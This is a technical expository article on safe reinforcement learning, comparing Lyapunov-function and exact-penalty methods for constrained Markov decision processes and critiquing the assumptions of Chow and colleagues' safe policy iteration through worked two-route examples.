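# Lyapunov functions and exact penalties in safe reinforcement learning

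## Constrained decision problems and two ways to solve them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in a sequence of situations. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the expected total of some harm to stay under a fixed limit while the agent pursues its task. In an example from *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023), a robot has to learn to run without putting too much torque on its joints. Researchers usually state such problems as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), and the standard reference on these is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

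Two families of methods for solving CMDPs search over the agent's behaviour directly. One borrows Lyapunov functions from control theory, where engineers use them to analyse the stability of physical systems. Its main source is *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018). The other uses exact penalties, and its main example is the algorithm P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022). The difficulty for both is that a limit on a total makes the agent's decisions in different places depend on one another.

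### The problem and its terms

A state x describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in that state. After the agent takes the action, the environment moves to state x′ with probability P(x′|x,a). A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of taking each action a in each state x.

In the version of Chow and colleagues, every step brings an ordinary cost c(x,a), such as time or fuel, and a constraint cost d(x), which measures harm. A run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the length of a run has a fixed upper bound. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a run from the start state and D(π) for the expected total constraint cost. The problem is then to

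minimise C(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d₀,

where d₀ is the budget. A policy that keeps within the budget is feasible.

Zhang and colleagues instead maximise a discounted reward, in which a reward that arrives t steps into the run is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. They discount the constraint costs in the same way, call the limit d, and allow several limits at once. These are mostly differences in notation and setup, since a cost is a negative reward, and Chow and colleagues remark that a discount can replace their own assumption about the length of runs. But discounting also makes later harm count less against the budget. With γ = 0.99, a unit of harm at step 200 uses only about 0.13 of a unit of budget.

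The limit also applies to an average over runs. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that this is weaker than a limit that holds at every time step, and different from a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set. Suppose the constraint cost is 1 in a hazardous state and 0 elsewhere, so that D(π) is the expected number of visits to hazards. A policy that makes 500 visits in one run out of a hundred and none in the others meets a budget of 5. A budget below 1 does limit the probability of visiting a hazard at all. Chow and colleagues show that this probability is never more than the expected number of visits, so a budget of 0.25 caps it at one in four.

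Two more tools come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected total that is still to come if the agent follows the policy from there. The Bellman operator T takes any guess V at that function, for any per-step cost h, and improves it by looking one step ahead:

TV(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · ( h(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) ).

In words, the new guess for a state is the cost of one step plus the old guess for the next state. The true value function is the only one that T leaves unchanged, and applying T repeatedly leads to it from any starting guess. Without a budget, this one-step view is enough to solve the whole problem, because the agent can pick the best action in each state separately, and some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. This no longer works with a budget, because how much harm the agent is allowed in one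 state depends on how much it incurs in the others.

### A choice between two routes

In a simple example, an agent has one decision to make. From the start state, a short route to the goal has a cost of 2 and passes through a hazard state with a constraint cost of 1. A long route has a cost of 6 and passes through a safe state. The constraint budget is 0.25.

A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the short route. The harm still to come is 1 at the hazard state and 0 at the safe state, so one application of the Bellman operator gives p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p at the start. The expected cost is 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p. Cost falls as p rises, so the agent should take the short route as often as the budget allows. The optimal policy is therefore p = 0.25, with an expected cost of 5.

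The best policy chooses its route by tossing a coin. A deterministic policy can only take the long route, at a cost of 6. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows, with a similar two-state problem, that banning randomness can worsen performance by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. In that problem the right probability also depends on how likely the agent is to begin in each state, so no single stationary policy is best from every start. The post notes that randomness can be hard to justify, since a customer or regulator may want to know why the system acted differently on different days. But banning it also makes the problem computationally harder. Checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, while the same check takes polynomial time if randomness is allowed and there is a single constraint.

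### Linear programming when the model is known

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, and states and actions are finite in number, linear programming solves the problem exactly. It works through a change of variables. The expected cost is an awkward function of the policy, because the chance of reaching a distant state is a product of many action probabilities. It is a linear function of the occupancy measure ρ(x,a), which is the expected number of times in a run that the agent is in state x and takes action a. So one can

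minimise Σ ρ(x,a) · c(x,a) subject to Σ ρ(x,a) · d(x) ≤ d₀,

with two further conditions. No ρ(x,a) may be negative, and the expected number of departures from each state has to equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the beginning of the run as one arrival at the start state. Every ρ that meets these two conditions belongs to some policy, which one recovers by dividing: π(a|x) is ρ(x,a) over the sum of ρ(x,·) across all actions. In states that the agent never visits the division fails, and there, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, any choice will do.

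For the two routes, the short choice has occupancy p and the long choice has occupancy 1 − p. The budget caps p at 0.25, and the programme returns p = 0.25.

Chow and colleagues put the work of solving the programme at the order of the cube of the number of states times the number of actions, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by eight. The programme also requires every transition probability in advance, and an agent that learns by trial and error does not know them.

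### The Lagrangian, and why a fixed charge fails

The usual alternative moves the budget into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = C(π) + λ · ( D(π) − d₀ ),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit of constraint cost. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and picks λ to make L as large as possible. Against a policy that exceeds the budget the opponent can push L to infinity, and against a feasible one nothing beats λ = 0, or an L of plain C(π). Minimising over policies against this opponent is therefore the original problem again. If at least one policy is strictly inside the budget, the order of the two moves makes no difference to the value. This is strong duality, the result behind the title of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). For finite problems *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*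 (2026) has a short proof: the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, and ordinary linear-programming duality does the rest.

With two routes, L is 6 − 4p + λ(p − 0.25). The minimum of L over p is 2 + 0.75λ for λ below 4 and 6 − 0.25λ for λ above 4. The two lines meet at λ = 4, where the value is 5, the same as the constrained optimum. The multiplier of 4 is also the rate at which the best cost falls as the budget increases, so raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers the best cost from 5 to 4.6.

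Even with the correct charge of 4 for every visit to the hazard, the agent still needs the budget to choose p. With a charge of 3.9, the short route totals 5.9, less than the other route's 6, so the agent always takes it and incurs four times the permitted harm. With a charge of 4.1, the short route totals 6.1, so the agent never takes it and the budget goes unused. At exactly 4, both routes total 6, so every p ties, including p = 1 as well as the optimal p = 0.25.

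The 2020 blog post calls the argument for a fixed penalty "seriously flawed", and Moskovitz and colleagues call it the scalarization fallacy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. If the weights on the first two regions are both below 1, the agent neglects them; if one weight is the larger and above 1, the agent stays in that region permanently; and if both are exactly 1, all policies score the same. The paper also proves that every optimal policy is among the policies that are best at the optimal multiplier, though these may include many that are not optimal. The appendix of Chow and colleagues' paper states that minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier gives the optimal policy,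 which is safe to assume only where the minimiser is unique. A more sophisticated penalty would not help either if it depended only on the state and action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed reward function can express the wider class of problems to which CMDPs belong.

The two-route example probably makes the problem look worse than it often is. With a budget of 0, any charge above 4 gives the right answer, and with a budget of 1 or more, no charge is necessary. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise exempt limits close to the highest or lowest attainable value from the problem. When there are many states, a small change in the charge may change the agent's choice in only one, so the jump in harm could be much smaller than the example's jump from 0 to 1. The designer still cannot determine the right charge from the budget alone, and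 may find no charge that makes the harm equal the budget.

### Primal-dual and primal methods

Primal-dual methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the multiplier λ. They raise λ if the policy exceeded the budget in the last round and lower it if the policy came in under budget.

In the two-route example, the agent chooses the best p for the current λ in each round, and λ then changes by the overshoot D(π) − d₀. If λ starts at 3.9, the agent takes the short route and overshoots by 0.75, so λ rises to 4.65. The agent then takes the long route for three rounds while λ falls by 0.25 a round, back to 3.9, and the cycle repeats. Over the four rounds, the average p is 0.25 and the average cost is 5, which is exactly optimal. But no single round has a policy near p = 0.25, and in every fourth round the agent is certain to cross the hazard.

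Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the standard guarantee for primal-dual methods covers the average of all the policies during training, while the last policy can keep cycling. When they trained a simulated walker under a height limit, it swung between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run, although the curves averaged over several runs looked stable. Averaging the parameters of a neural network does not recover the average policy, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who has to deploy one network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that stopping a primal-dual method at some iteration does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

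One repair, from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is to keep updating the multiplier after training and feed it to the policy as part of the state. Moskovitz and colleagues change the gradient steps of both the policy and the multiplier, and prove that the last policy then converges. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other repairs, including controllers that react to how fast the violation is changing as well as to its accumulated size.

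Chow and colleagues also object that a primal-dual method, even if it converges, may produce unsafe intermediate policies, which a learning agent has to carry out to collect data. They added in 2018 that no convergence rates were known. Zhang and colleagues could cite such rates four years later, but still found the methods sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. *SGPC* (2026) still describes the problem near the budget, where the multiplier shrinks once the policy is inside the safe set, and the reward then dominates and may pull the policy out again.

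Primal methods update only the policy. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as methods that restrict or correct each update according to feasibility. Its first example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO, 2017), which solves a small constrained problem at every step. Zhang and colleagues object that CPO and related methods approximate the constraint, so the policies they learn only nearly satisfy it. They also object that these methods need extra interaction with the environment to recover if they start from an infeasible policy.

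Lyapunov methods and P3O are both primal in this sense, but they handle the budget differently. A Lyapunov method starts from a policy known to be feasible and uses it to build a Lyapunov function, which bounds the constraint cost still to come from each state. It then restricts the agent in each state to action probabilities that respect the bound. An exact-penalty method such as P3O drops the budget as a constraint and adds to the objective a finite weight times the amount by which the policy exceeds it, so harm within the budget is not penalized. The Lyapunov method replaces the single limit on the total with a simple linear limit in every state, so its result is only loosely "unconstrained", a term people sometimes use for both.

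## What is proved: from a total budget to a limit in every state

Limits on the probability of being in particular states make the agent's decisions depend on one another, just as a budget does. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) notes that under such limits, backward induction, which works out the best actions from the last step to the first, no longer finds the optimal policy.

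Chow and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Lyapunov function to give each state its own allowance of harm. Their proof that the total then stays within the budget is short and sound. They also prove that the optimal policy fits within these allowances, provided that the known feasible policy they start from is close enough to it. This second result is much weaker than it looks, because its assumption holds only if the starting policy is already optimal or the budget does not affect the best attainable cost.

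### Lyapunov functions in control theory

In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system runs. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) gives as examples the kinetic energy of a ball rolling against friction and the energy stored in the spring of a wristwatch. An engineer with such a function for the ball knows that it will stop, even without knowing where or when.

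Perkins and Barto used this idea to constrain a learning agent. The designer supplies a function L and a target set of states, and allows the agent only actions that reach the target or lower L by at least some fixed amount. If L is 10 at the start and every action lowers it by at least 0.5, the agent arrives within 20 steps. This guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, including one that picks at random among the allowed actions. In a noisy environment, where no action is certain to lower L, they assume that L has an upper limit and that each step has at least some fixed probability of lowering it by the required amount. The agent then still reaches the target with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how many steps it takes. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable function may be hard to find, and that the restriction may rule out behaviour that is safe and performs better.

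*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to recover. The agent has to stay in a region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves under the current policy and from which it eventually returns to a goal state. A Lyapunov function v makes it possible to verify such a region by checking single steps instead of following every trajectory to its end. If v falls after one step from every state where v is at most c, those states form a region of attraction. Since the agent has to learn the dynamics from data, the check uses a pessimistic estimate of the next value of v, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

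Berkenkamp and colleagues take v as given in their theory but use a value function in their experiments. If the cost is positive in every state other than the goal, the value function, which measures the remaining cost, falls at each step by the cost of that step, so it is itself a Lyapunov function.

Chow and colleagues start from a similar observation but apply it to harm. They construct the Lyapunov function from a known feasible policy instead of asking a designer for it, and the function encodes a budget, not stability. This use of the name is unusual, since Kushwaha and Biron describe Lyapunov functions as the usual certificates for stability and barrier functions as the usual ones for satisfying constraints. Whether a Lyapunov function is used for stability or for a budget, an inequality about one step implies something about the whole run.

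### An allowance for every state

Write D(π,x) for the expected constraint cost still to come from state x under policy π, so that D(π,x₀) is the D(π) of the original problem. The known feasible policy is the baseline policy, π_B. A Lyapunov function for this baseline is a non-negative function L of the state that meets three conditions:

1. In every non-terminal state x, d(x) + Σₐ π_B(a|x) · Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x).
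2. In the terminal state, L is 0.
3. At the start, L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

L(x) can be read as an allowance for the harm that the agent may still incur, on average, from x onwards. Under condition 1, the harm in the current state plus the average allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. At least one such function always exists, because the baseline's own future harm, D(π_B,x), meets condition 1 with equality and meets the other two conditions since the baseline is feasible.

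The induced policies of L are the policies that meet condition 1 in every state when their own action probabilities replace the baseline's. All of them are feasible. To see this, let the agent follow an induced policy π through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Condition 1 at x₀ gives a lower bound on L(x₀) that contains L(x₁), condition 1 at x₁ gives a lower bound on L(x₁), and so on along the run:

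L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + L(x₁) ] ≥ E[ d(x₀) + d(x₁) + L(x₂) ] ≥ … ≥ D(π).

The chain ends at the terminal state, where L is 0, so only the accumulated harm D(π) remains. It is at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀. Starting the chain at another state x shows that D(π,x) ≤ L(x).

The proof does not use the baseline. The baseline matters only because it meets condition 1 itself, so at least one induced policy exists.

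Condition 1 at x depends only on the action probabilities at x, and it is linear in them. The agent can therefore choose its probabilities in each state separately, and any combination of permitted choices is safe. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) uses the same construction with discounted costs.

In the two-route example, suppose the baseline always takes the long route. If L is the baseline's harm to come, it is 1 at the hazard state and 0 at the safe state and the start. Condition 1 at the start is then p ≤ 0, so the agent cannot improve on the baseline. Raising L at the start to 0.25 changes the condition to p ≤ 0.25, which admits the optimal policy. But if the designer also raises L to 0.25 at the safe state, the condition becomes p + 0.25(1 − p) ≤ 0.25, and p must again be 0. Safety is therefore easy to get, but performance depends on where the designer adds the baseline's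 unused budget to L.

### Two older ways to set local limits

Chow and colleagues compare their method with two older surrogates, which replace the budget with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. Any policy that either surrogate returns is feasible.

The step-wise surrogate divides the budget equally among the steps of the longest possible run. If that run has T̄ steps, the expected constraint cost of the next state may never exceed d₀/T̄. In the two-route example, a run has two steps, from the start to the middle state and from there to the goal, so the limit is 0.125. This caps p at 0.125 and gives an expected cost of 5.5, compared with an optimum of 5. The surrogate assigns the other half of the budget to the step into the goal, where no harm can occur.

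The waste can be much greater in longer runs. In Chow and colleagues' grid-world experiments, a run lasts up to 200 steps and the budget allows five obstacle hits on average. The step-wise limit is then 0.025, so the agent can never take a step that is likely to hit an obstacle.

The super-martingale surrogate, which Chow and colleagues trace to a 1998 paper on multi-criteria reinforcement learning, overstates the harm to come instead. It solves

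V(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · max{ d₀, d(x) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) }

and accepts a policy only if V(x₀) ≤ d₀. For the two routes, V is 1 at the hazard state and 0.25 at the safe state, which makes it p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.75p, at the start. Only p = 0 passes, at a cost of 6.

Because of the maximum inside the sum, every action counts as using at least the whole budget. A harmless action therefore cannot make up for a harmful one, and each action the agent might take has to fit within the budget by itself. This excludes the kind of coin toss that is optimal in the example. A Lyapunov function can do better than both surrogates because its allowances can differ between states and can exceed the budget. The one that admits the optimal policy here has an allowance of 1 at the hazard state, four times d₀, which is safe because the agent seldom goes there.

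### Making room for the optimal policy

Let π⋆ be an optimal policy. An obvious candidate for L is D(π⋆,x), the expected future harm under that policy, because π⋆ then meets condition 1 with equality. Chow and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that there is an auxiliary cost ε(x), added to d in each state, such that the baseline's expected total of d + ε from x onwards equals D(π⋆,x).

The auxiliary cost follows from comparing two Bellman equations. Under the optimal policy, D(π⋆,x) is d(x) plus the average of D(π⋆,x′) over the next states that π⋆ leads to. For the baseline to produce the same function, it has to be d(x) + ε(x) plus the average over the next states that π_B leads to. Subtracting one from the other gives

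ε(x) = Σₐ ( π⋆(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) · Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · D(π⋆,x′).

So ε(x) is the additional future harm that the optimal policy incurs by acting differently from the baseline in x. In the two-route example, if the baseline takes the short route with probability p_B, ε(x) is 0.25 − p_B at the start and 0 elsewhere. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two policies, which reverses the sign, but this error does not affect the bounds that follow.

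A more serious problem is that the paper calls the resulting function a Lyapunov function for the baseline, which is true only if ε is nonnegative in every state. If the baseline uses its budget at a late fork where the optimal policy uses none, ε is negative there and the baseline violates condition 1.

In any case nobody can compute ε without knowing π⋆, as both Chow and colleagues and *SCPO* (2023), a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, point out. Chow and colleagues therefore replace ε by an upper bound. Let TV(x) be the total variation distance between the two policies in state x, which is half the sum of |π⋆(a|x) − π_B(a|x)| over the actions. It is the share of probability that one would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. If D_max is the largest constraint cost of a single step, the harm to come is never more than T̄ · D_max, and so ε(x) lies between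 −b(x) and b(x), where

b(x) = 2 · T̄ · D_max · TV(x).

The paper calls this bound ε with a star. Let L_b(x) be the baseline's expected total of d + b from x. Since b is never negative, the baseline meets condition 1 for L_b. And since b is at least as large as ε, L_b is at least as large as the harm to come under either policy. It remains to show that L_b(x₀) is within the budget and that π⋆ also meets condition 1. For this the paper introduces Assumption 1, which requires two inequalities:

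max b ≤ ( d₀ − D(π_B) ) / T̄,

max b ≤ D_max · ( T̄ · D_max − D̄ ) / ( T̄ · D_max + D̄ ).

Here max b is the largest value of b in any state, and D̄ is the largest expected harm any policy can incur from any state.

The inequality with d₀ keeps L_b within the budget at the start. A run has at most T̄ steps, so the baseline collects at most T̄ · max b in auxiliary cost, which must fit within the budget the baseline leaves unused. The inequality with D̄ ensures that condition 1 holds for the optimal policy π⋆. Adding b raises the allowance in x, but it also raises the allowances in the states that π⋆ goes to next, and the inequality makes the increase in x large enough to cover those increases. Theorem 1 follows from these two inequalities and states that, under Assumption 1, the induced policies of L_b include an optimal policy.

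### The safe Bellman operator

Once L_b is fixed, the agent can go back to solving the problem one state at a time. The safe Bellman operator of Chow and colleagues takes a guess V at the cost still to come and replaces it by

min Σₐ π(a|x) · ( c(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) ),

where the minimum is over the action probabilities in x that meet condition 1 for L_b. In the terminal state the result is 0. This is the ordinary Bellman operator for the best policy, with a restricted choice in each state. The choice is a small linear programme with one limit in addition to the usual rules for probabilities, so the agent never needs to mix more than two actions.

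Chow and colleagues show that the operator is a contraction, so each application brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the same function V⋆ from any starting guess. If Assumption 1 holds, then by Theorem 2, V⋆(x₀) is the optimal cost of the original constrained problem, and the policy that attains the minimum in every state is optimal.

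The operator's minimising policy is an induced policy and therefore feasible, so its cost cannot be below the optimum. By Theorem 1, π⋆ is among the policies that the operator chooses from, so the minimum cannot be above the cost of π⋆. The first step needs Assumption 1 because the induced policies are sure to be feasible only if L_b(x₀) is within the budget, and the second needs it because π⋆ has to meet condition 1. If the operator uses another function that meets all three conditions instead of L_b, it finds the best of that function's induced policies, which is safe but may not be optimal. With allowances of 0.25, 1 and 0 for the start, hazard and safe states, the operator minimises 6 − 4p subject to p ≤ 0.25 and returns the correct cost of 5.

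The contraction depends on the assumption that every run ends, since without a discount a Bellman operator is not a contraction in general. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called a fixed maximum length for runs a very restrictive condition. If the agent can return to a state once, it can return any number of times, so under a fixed maximum no state may occur twice in a run. The reviewer remarked that the paper's own experiments seem to break this rule, and an agent in a grid world can indeed walk back to where it was. Either using a discount or making the step count part of the state would repair the theory, but the second would turn 625 grid cells and 200 steps into 125,000 states.

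### How close the baseline has to be

Assumption 1 is demanding even at first sight. Writing out b in the inequality with d₀ gives

TV(x) ≤ ( d₀ − D(π_B) ) / ( 2 · T̄² · D_max )

in every state. For a budget of 5, runs of up to 200 steps and a constraint cost of 1 per obstacle, a baseline that never hits an obstacle could differ from the optimal policy by at most 1 part in 16,000. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions in a state differ there by 1.

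If the optimal policy uses the whole budget, only an optimal baseline can satisfy the assumption. The derivation below is original and does not come from Chow and colleagues or the later papers cited here.

Suppose D(π⋆) = d₀. By Lemma 1, D(π⋆) is the baseline's harm, D(π_B), plus the expected total of ε over a run of the baseline. The unused budget, d₀ − D(π_B), therefore equals that expected total. Since a run has at most T̄ steps, the unused budget is at most T̄ times the largest ε.

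Next, ε(x) is at most half of b(x). Changing the baseline's action probabilities in x to those of the optimal policy moves a total probability of TV(x) from some actions to others. The future harm after any action lies between 0 and T̄ · D_max, so this change adds at most TV(x) · T̄ · D_max, which is b(x)/2. The extra factor of 2 in b comes from counting the probability removed from actions as if it also added harm.

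Putting these together,

d₀ − D(π_B) ≤ ½ · T̄ · max b.

Assumption 1 requires the opposite, that d₀ − D(π_B) is at least T̄ · max b. Both conditions can hold only if max b is 0. Then TV is 0 in every state, and the baseline is π⋆.

The two-route example confirms this. T̄ is 2, D_max is 1, and TV at the start is 0.25 − p_B, so b is 4(0.25 − p_B). The assumption requires b to be at most (0.25 − p_B)/2, an eighth of its actual value. For a baseline that always takes the long route, b is 1 and the limit is 0.125. With p_B = 0.24, b is 0.04 and the limit is 0.005. Choosing a baseline closer to the optimum does not help, because the unused budget shrinks in proportion to the distance. The candidate function L_b is 1 − 3p_B at the start, which exceeds the budget of 0.25 for every p_B below 0.25.

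If the optimal policy π⋆ leaves an amount s of the budget unused, the same steps give T̄ · max b ≤ 2s, so a baseline slightly different from π⋆ may qualify. But in that case π⋆ would be optimal even without the budget. If some policy outside the budget had a lower cost, mixing a little of its occupancy measure into that of π⋆ would lower the cost while using only part of s, which contradicts the optimality of π⋆. Theorem 2 therefore covers problems where the budget does not affect the best cost, and problems where the baseline is already optimal.

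Better constants would not fix the argument. When the optimal policy uses the whole budget, the exact ε makes the allowance at the start equal to d₀. If an upper bound exceeds ε in even one state that the baseline visits, the allowance rises above d₀ and condition 3 fails. For any feasible baseline, the example does have a Lyapunov function that admits the optimal policy, but one cannot find it by overestimating ε.

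### What others have made of the assumption

Published discussion of Assumption 1 has concentrated on whether it can be checked. Chow and colleagues call this challenging because it requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown policy. A NIPS reviewer objected that the condition "is not verifiable computationally" and, after reading the authors' reply, favoured accepting the paper but was still torn about the strong assumptions. *SCPO* notes that the assumption limits the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy. None of them concludes that the assumption must fail when the budget binds and the baseline is not yet optimal.

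Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, come closest to the difficulty, and offer another way to get from a total budget to limits in each state. Their agent estimates the harm to come in the usual way and also the expected harm so far, which they call a backward value function. In every state, the two together, with the current state's harm counted once, have to stay within the budget. To prove that each new policy is feasible, they assume that it differs from the last one by no more than

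( d₀ − D(π_k) ) / ( 2 · D_max · T² ),

where π_k is the current policy and T the length of a run. This is the same expression that limits the distance to the optimum in Chow and colleagues' theory. Here it limits the size of an update, which a designer can control without knowing the optimal policy.

The drawback of this improvement is that the permitted update shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the budget. Satija and colleagues also acknowledge that their limits are stricter than the original constraint and that the final policy may be suboptimal by an unknown amount. Taken literally, their condition cannot hold at the hazard state of the two-route example, where a single visit costs 1 and the budget is 0.25. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem because it can assign that state an allowance of 1.

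None of this affects the Lyapunov method's guarantee of feasibility. In their algorithms, Chow and colleagues choose an auxiliary cost by linear programming to fit the baseline's unused budget, without using b. They then make each improved policy the next baseline, and argue that once a baseline is sufficiently close to optimal, Theorem 1 ensures that the method can reach the optimal policy. But if the budget binds, a baseline is "sufficiently close" only when it is already optimal, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect the algorithms to close the remaining gap to the optimum.

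## What is proved: safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

For problems with known transition probabilities, Chow and colleagues base two algorithms on the Lyapunov conditions, safe policy iteration (SPI) and safe value iteration (SVI). Both adapt standard methods of dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem by repeated one-step calculations. Ordinary policy iteration computes the value function of the current policy, uses it to pick better actions in every state, and repeats. Ordinary value iteration skips the full evaluation and repeatedly applies the Bellman operator for the best action. The safe versions allow only action probabilities that meet condition 1, and they rebuild the Lyapunov function from the latest policy in every round.

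If the starting policy is feasible, both algorithms keep every policy within the budget, and SPI also never makes the policy worse. Neither comes with a proof that it reaches the optimum, and in small examples SPI gets permanently stuck at a suboptimal policy.

### Choosing the auxiliary cost

Call the baseline's unused budget its slack, and write N(x) for the expected number of visits that the baseline makes to state x in a run. With an auxiliary cost ε, the allowance at the start is the baseline's harm plus the sum of N(x) · ε(x), and it has to stay within d₀. Chow and colleagues choose ε by solving a linear programme:

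maximise Σₓ ε(x) subject to Σₓ N(x) · ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D(π_B) and ε(x) ≥ 0 in every state.

Their reasoning is that a larger auxiliary cost permits more policies, which improves the chance that an optimal one is among them.

The solution to the programme assigns all the slack to the state that the baseline visits least and sets ε to 0 everywhere else. Raising ε(x) by one unit uses N(x) units of slack, so each unit of slack increases the total most in that state. If the slack is 2 and the baseline visits the state once in a hundred runs on average, the state receives an auxiliary cost of 200.

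The paper also gives a simpler alternative, using the same ε in every state. Since the visits to all states add up to the length of a run, the largest constant that fits is the slack divided by the expected length. If finding that length takes too much computation, dividing by the upper bound T̄ instead gives a smaller ε, which is still safe. The neural-network versions of the algorithms use a constant, while the listings of SPI and SVI specify the linear programme.

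### Safe policy iteration

SPI starts from a feasible policy π₀. Chow and colleagues suggest the policy that minimises the constraint cost, which ordinary dynamic programming can find by treating harm as the only cost. If even that policy exceeds the budget, the problem has no solution. Round k then has three steps:

1. Take the current policy π_k as the baseline, choose the auxiliary cost ε_k, and compute the Lyapunov function L_k, which is the baseline's expected total of d + ε_k from each state.
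2. Compute V_k(x), the expected cost still to come from each state under π_k.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that minimise Σₐ π(a|x) · ( c(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V_k(x′) ) among those that meet condition 1 for L_k. Together these choices form π_{k+1}.

The first part of the paper's Proposition 1 is that π_{k+1} is feasible if π_k is. The constraint in the linear programme keeps L_k(x₀) within the budget. Because ε_k is never negative, π_k meets condition 1, so every state has at least one permitted choice. The chain of inequalities in the previous section shows that any policy made up of permitted choices is feasible, and π_{k+1} is such a policy. By induction, every policy the algorithm produces stays within the budget.

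The second part states that the cost from any state never rises. The probabilities of π_k were allowed in the minimisation in step 3 and would have given exactly V_k(x), so TV_k(x) ≤ V_k(x) in every state, where T is the Bellman operator for the new policy π_{k+1}. T preserves inequalities, so applying it again gives TTV_k ≤ TV_k ≤ V_k, and so on. These iterates converge to the cost of π_{k+1}, which is therefore at most V_k(x) in every state.

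The costs converge because they never rise and cannot fall below those of the best policy without a budget. The policies may still fail to converge, because several can have the same cost. For the third part of the proposition, Chow and colleagues therefore add a strictly concave term to the linear programme and a strictly convex term to the minimisation in step 3. Each problem then has at most one solution, and they argue that the policy must stop changing once the costs do.

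This part of the proof is looser than the other two. It infers that the costs stop changing from the fact that they change by less and less, which does not follow. The regulariser in step 3 also causes a problem for the second part, since the minimiser of cost plus regulariser may have a higher cost than π_k. Counting the regulariser as part of the cost would restore the monotone improvement, but only for the combined total. Convergence also does not imply that the limit is optimal.

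### How a larger auxiliary cost can permit less

The calculations in this part and the next are original, not taken from Chow and colleagues. In the two-route example, the policy that minimises harm always takes the long route, so SPI starts at p = 0 with a cost of 6 and a slack of 0.25.

Dividing the slack by the run length of 2 gives a constant auxiliary cost of 0.125 in each state. The allowances become 1.125 at the hazard state, 0.125 at the safe state and 0.25 at the start. Condition 1 at the start is 1.125p + 0.125(1 − p) ≤ 0.25, which simplifies to p ≤ 0.125. The agent takes the short route with the largest allowed probability, p = 0.125, and the cost falls to 5.5. In the next round the slack is 0.125 and p rises to 0.1875, and in the round after that p rises to 0.21875. Each round halves the distance from p to 0.25, so the cost falls to 5.25, then to 5.125, and approaches the optimum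 of 5.

The linear programme does much worse. From p = 0.125, the hazard state is visited least, 0.125 times per run, so it receives all the slack. This gives it an auxiliary cost of 0.125/0.125 = 1 and an allowance of 2. Condition 1 at the start becomes 2p ≤ 0.25, so p cannot exceed 0.125 and the policy never changes again. The same happens whenever the current probability of the short route, p_k, is between 0 and 0.25, because the hazard state then has an allowance of 0.25/p_k and the condition at the start reduces to p ≤ p_k.

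Putting all the slack on the start state instead reaches the optimum in one step. The three choices compare as follows for a baseline with p = 0.125:

| Where the slack goes | ε at start | ε at hazard | ε at safe state | Total ε | Largest permitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard state (linear programme) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Every state equally | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
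| Start state | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Here the largest total permits the least and the smallest permits the most. The reason is easier to see if one writes L(x) out as d(x) + ε(x) plus the baseline's average allowance at the next state, and subtracts the common terms from condition 1. What remains is

Σₐ ( π(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) · Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ ε(x).

The left side is the increase in the average next allowance when the agent changes its behaviour in x. So ε(x) gives the agent more freedom in x. But it also raises L(x), which limits how much the agent can choose actions that lead to x from other states. At the hazard state the agent has nothing to decide, so the extra freedom there has no use, while the higher allowance restricts the decision at the start.

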